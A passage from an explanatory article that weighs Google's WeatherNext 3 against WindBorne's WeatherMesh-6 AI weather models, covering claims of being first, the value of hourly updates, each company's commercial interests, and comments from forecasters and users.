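| First global AI model to give hourly values | No. Google advertised them for WeatherNext 2 in November 2025 |
| First global AI model with hourly runs, hourly values and a surface grid of about 10 km or finer | Possibly. WeatherMesh-6 has a coarser grid and three-hour steps |
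| Google's first global model to make a new forecast every hour | Yes |

Google's sentence naturally has the first meaning, and in that sense the claim is wrong. WindBorne may not have been first either, since IBM advertised hourly updates for GRAF, a physics-based global model, in 2019.

The fourth meaning describes a real advance. A solar farm operator checking when clouds will arrive tomorrow gets 24 hourly values from WeatherNext 3, but only eight values from the global version of WeatherMesh-6. WindBorne has advertised hourly steps for WeatherMesh in general, but lists only three-hourly steps for that version. The 2.5 km version of WeatherMesh-6 gives hourly values and updates every 15 minutes, but so far covers only the contiguous United States.

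**Do hourly updates help with wind?** Google tested the benefit of its hourly runs only for rain. WindBorne published a result for wind at 100 m, three days ahead, using forecasts from January to March 2026. The first run of each cycle had an error 7.4% smaller than that of ECMWF's AI ensemble, and the last run, five hours later, had an error 11.4% smaller. If the ECMWF error is 100, the two WindBorne errors are 92.6 and 88.6, so five hours of updates reduced the error by

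$$\frac{92.6-88.6}{92.6}\approx 4.3\%$$

That is a useful gain for a forecast three days ahead. It doesn't apply directly to WeatherNext 3, whose interim runs stop at 48 hours and add only satellite images. Part of the gain may also come from starting the forecast later. If WindBorne counts the three days from the start of the cycle, its last run predicts only 67 hours ahead.

Neither Google's nor WindBorne's launch material compares the two companies' models directly. WindBorne wrote in June that limited access to data had kept it from testing FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2. From indirect comparisons, it judged its own model competitive with FGN and perhaps slightly better. Google has since released WeatherNext 2's weights, so WindBorne could now run a direct comparison itself.

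WeatherNext 3 is harder to compare using past forecasts, because WindBorne's archive ends in March 2026, before the end of WeatherNext 3's training data.

WindBorne and Google both have money at stake. WindBorne's sales page *Energy Trading* offers forecasts to traders, who can profit from seeing a change in the wind before their competitors do. WindBorne also sells a blend of WeatherMesh and seven American and European models, none of them Google's. In October, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye* that the company had won a US Air Force deal worth up to $49 million. Google sells forecasts through its Weather API and charges for cloud services that customers use with the raw data. Claims to be "first" and "most accurate" help both companies sell, so their accuracy claims need outside tests. The run schedule is easier to trust, because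 any customer can see whether a new forecast arrives each hour.

### Comments from forecasters

Experts have said little about WeatherNext 3 itself. Germany's national weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, published an article about the model on 6 September. A reader who recommended the article online said it was about how AI models will probably coexist with physics-based ones.

The design of WeatherNext 3 supports that view, at least for now, because every run needs ECMWF's physics-based system. WindBorne's live forecasts no longer need that system, but the company trained its high-resolution model partly on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with a physics-based model.

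Most other expert comments are about earlier systems. The researchers quoted by Gear Live had studied other AI models, and the forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who praised Google's cyclone forecasts were referring to the 2025 season.

The most detailed technical doubts came from an anonymous participant in an online discussion of the announcement. Another participant had called the 5 km grid a huge improvement on other global models for many places. The critic replied that anyone who needs local detail would normally use a regional model, so the grid should be compared with those. The critic also called the 5 km spacing arbitrary, since the station head can predict temperature at any point.

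The station head's good results at withheld stations answer only part of this, because Rasp and colleagues compared it with other global models, not with a regional one such as HRRR. WindBorne compared its own 2.5 km model with HRRR and reported smaller errors for temperature and wind at every hour after the start of the forecast.

The critic also asked how well WeatherNext 3 handles sudden changes, such as a cold front or the cool air that rushes out of a thunderstorm. Average scores can hide errors in forecasting these changes. Suppose a front lowers the temperature by 8 °C and the model has it arriving an hour late. The forecast is wrong by 8 °C for that hour, but if it is right for the other 23, the average error for the day is only 0.33 °C.

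Outsiders can't run WeatherNext 3 on their own test cases, as the critic pointed out, but they can study this question with the published hourly forecasts. A researcher could score only the forecasts for hours when temperatures at weather stations fell sharply.

### Comments from users

Detailed reports from people who have used the WeatherNext 3 data are also rare. In the same online discussion, one participant expected the model to be a great help to the energy industry but hadn't seen anyone in the industry use it. Another thought the individual ensemble members were the best starting point for serious use but believed Google didn't provide them, though approved users can download all 64 from Cloud Storage.

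Opinions of Weather Lab, Google's public map site, were mixed. One visitor found it very easy to use. Another complained that it showed times in UTC and temperatures in imperial units by default, and didn't make clear what an initialization time was. Someone concerned with wildfires and shipping wanted wind direction shown as a compass bearing, which Google could easily calculate from the wind data it already publishes.

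Most complaints were about Google's everyday weather display. Several people said it showed no rain while it was pouring, even though other apps or a radar map showed the rain. One reported that the display in Search credited weather.com, and doubted that Google used its own models.

These complaints are weak evidence about WeatherNext 3, because Google uses MetNet for current rain and the next few hours. In places where MetNet relies on satellite images about an hour old, it can miss a shower that formed 20 minutes ago, while a nearby radar detects it within minutes. Many of the complaints also described long experience with the display, most of it presumably before September.

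One participant pointed out that the way people compare apps can also mislead them. Suppose Google's display and another app each miss one rainy day in ten, independently of each other. Someone who opens the second app only after Google has missed the rain will find it right nine times out of ten, and will probably conclude that it is much better. To compare the two fairly, they would have to check both every day.
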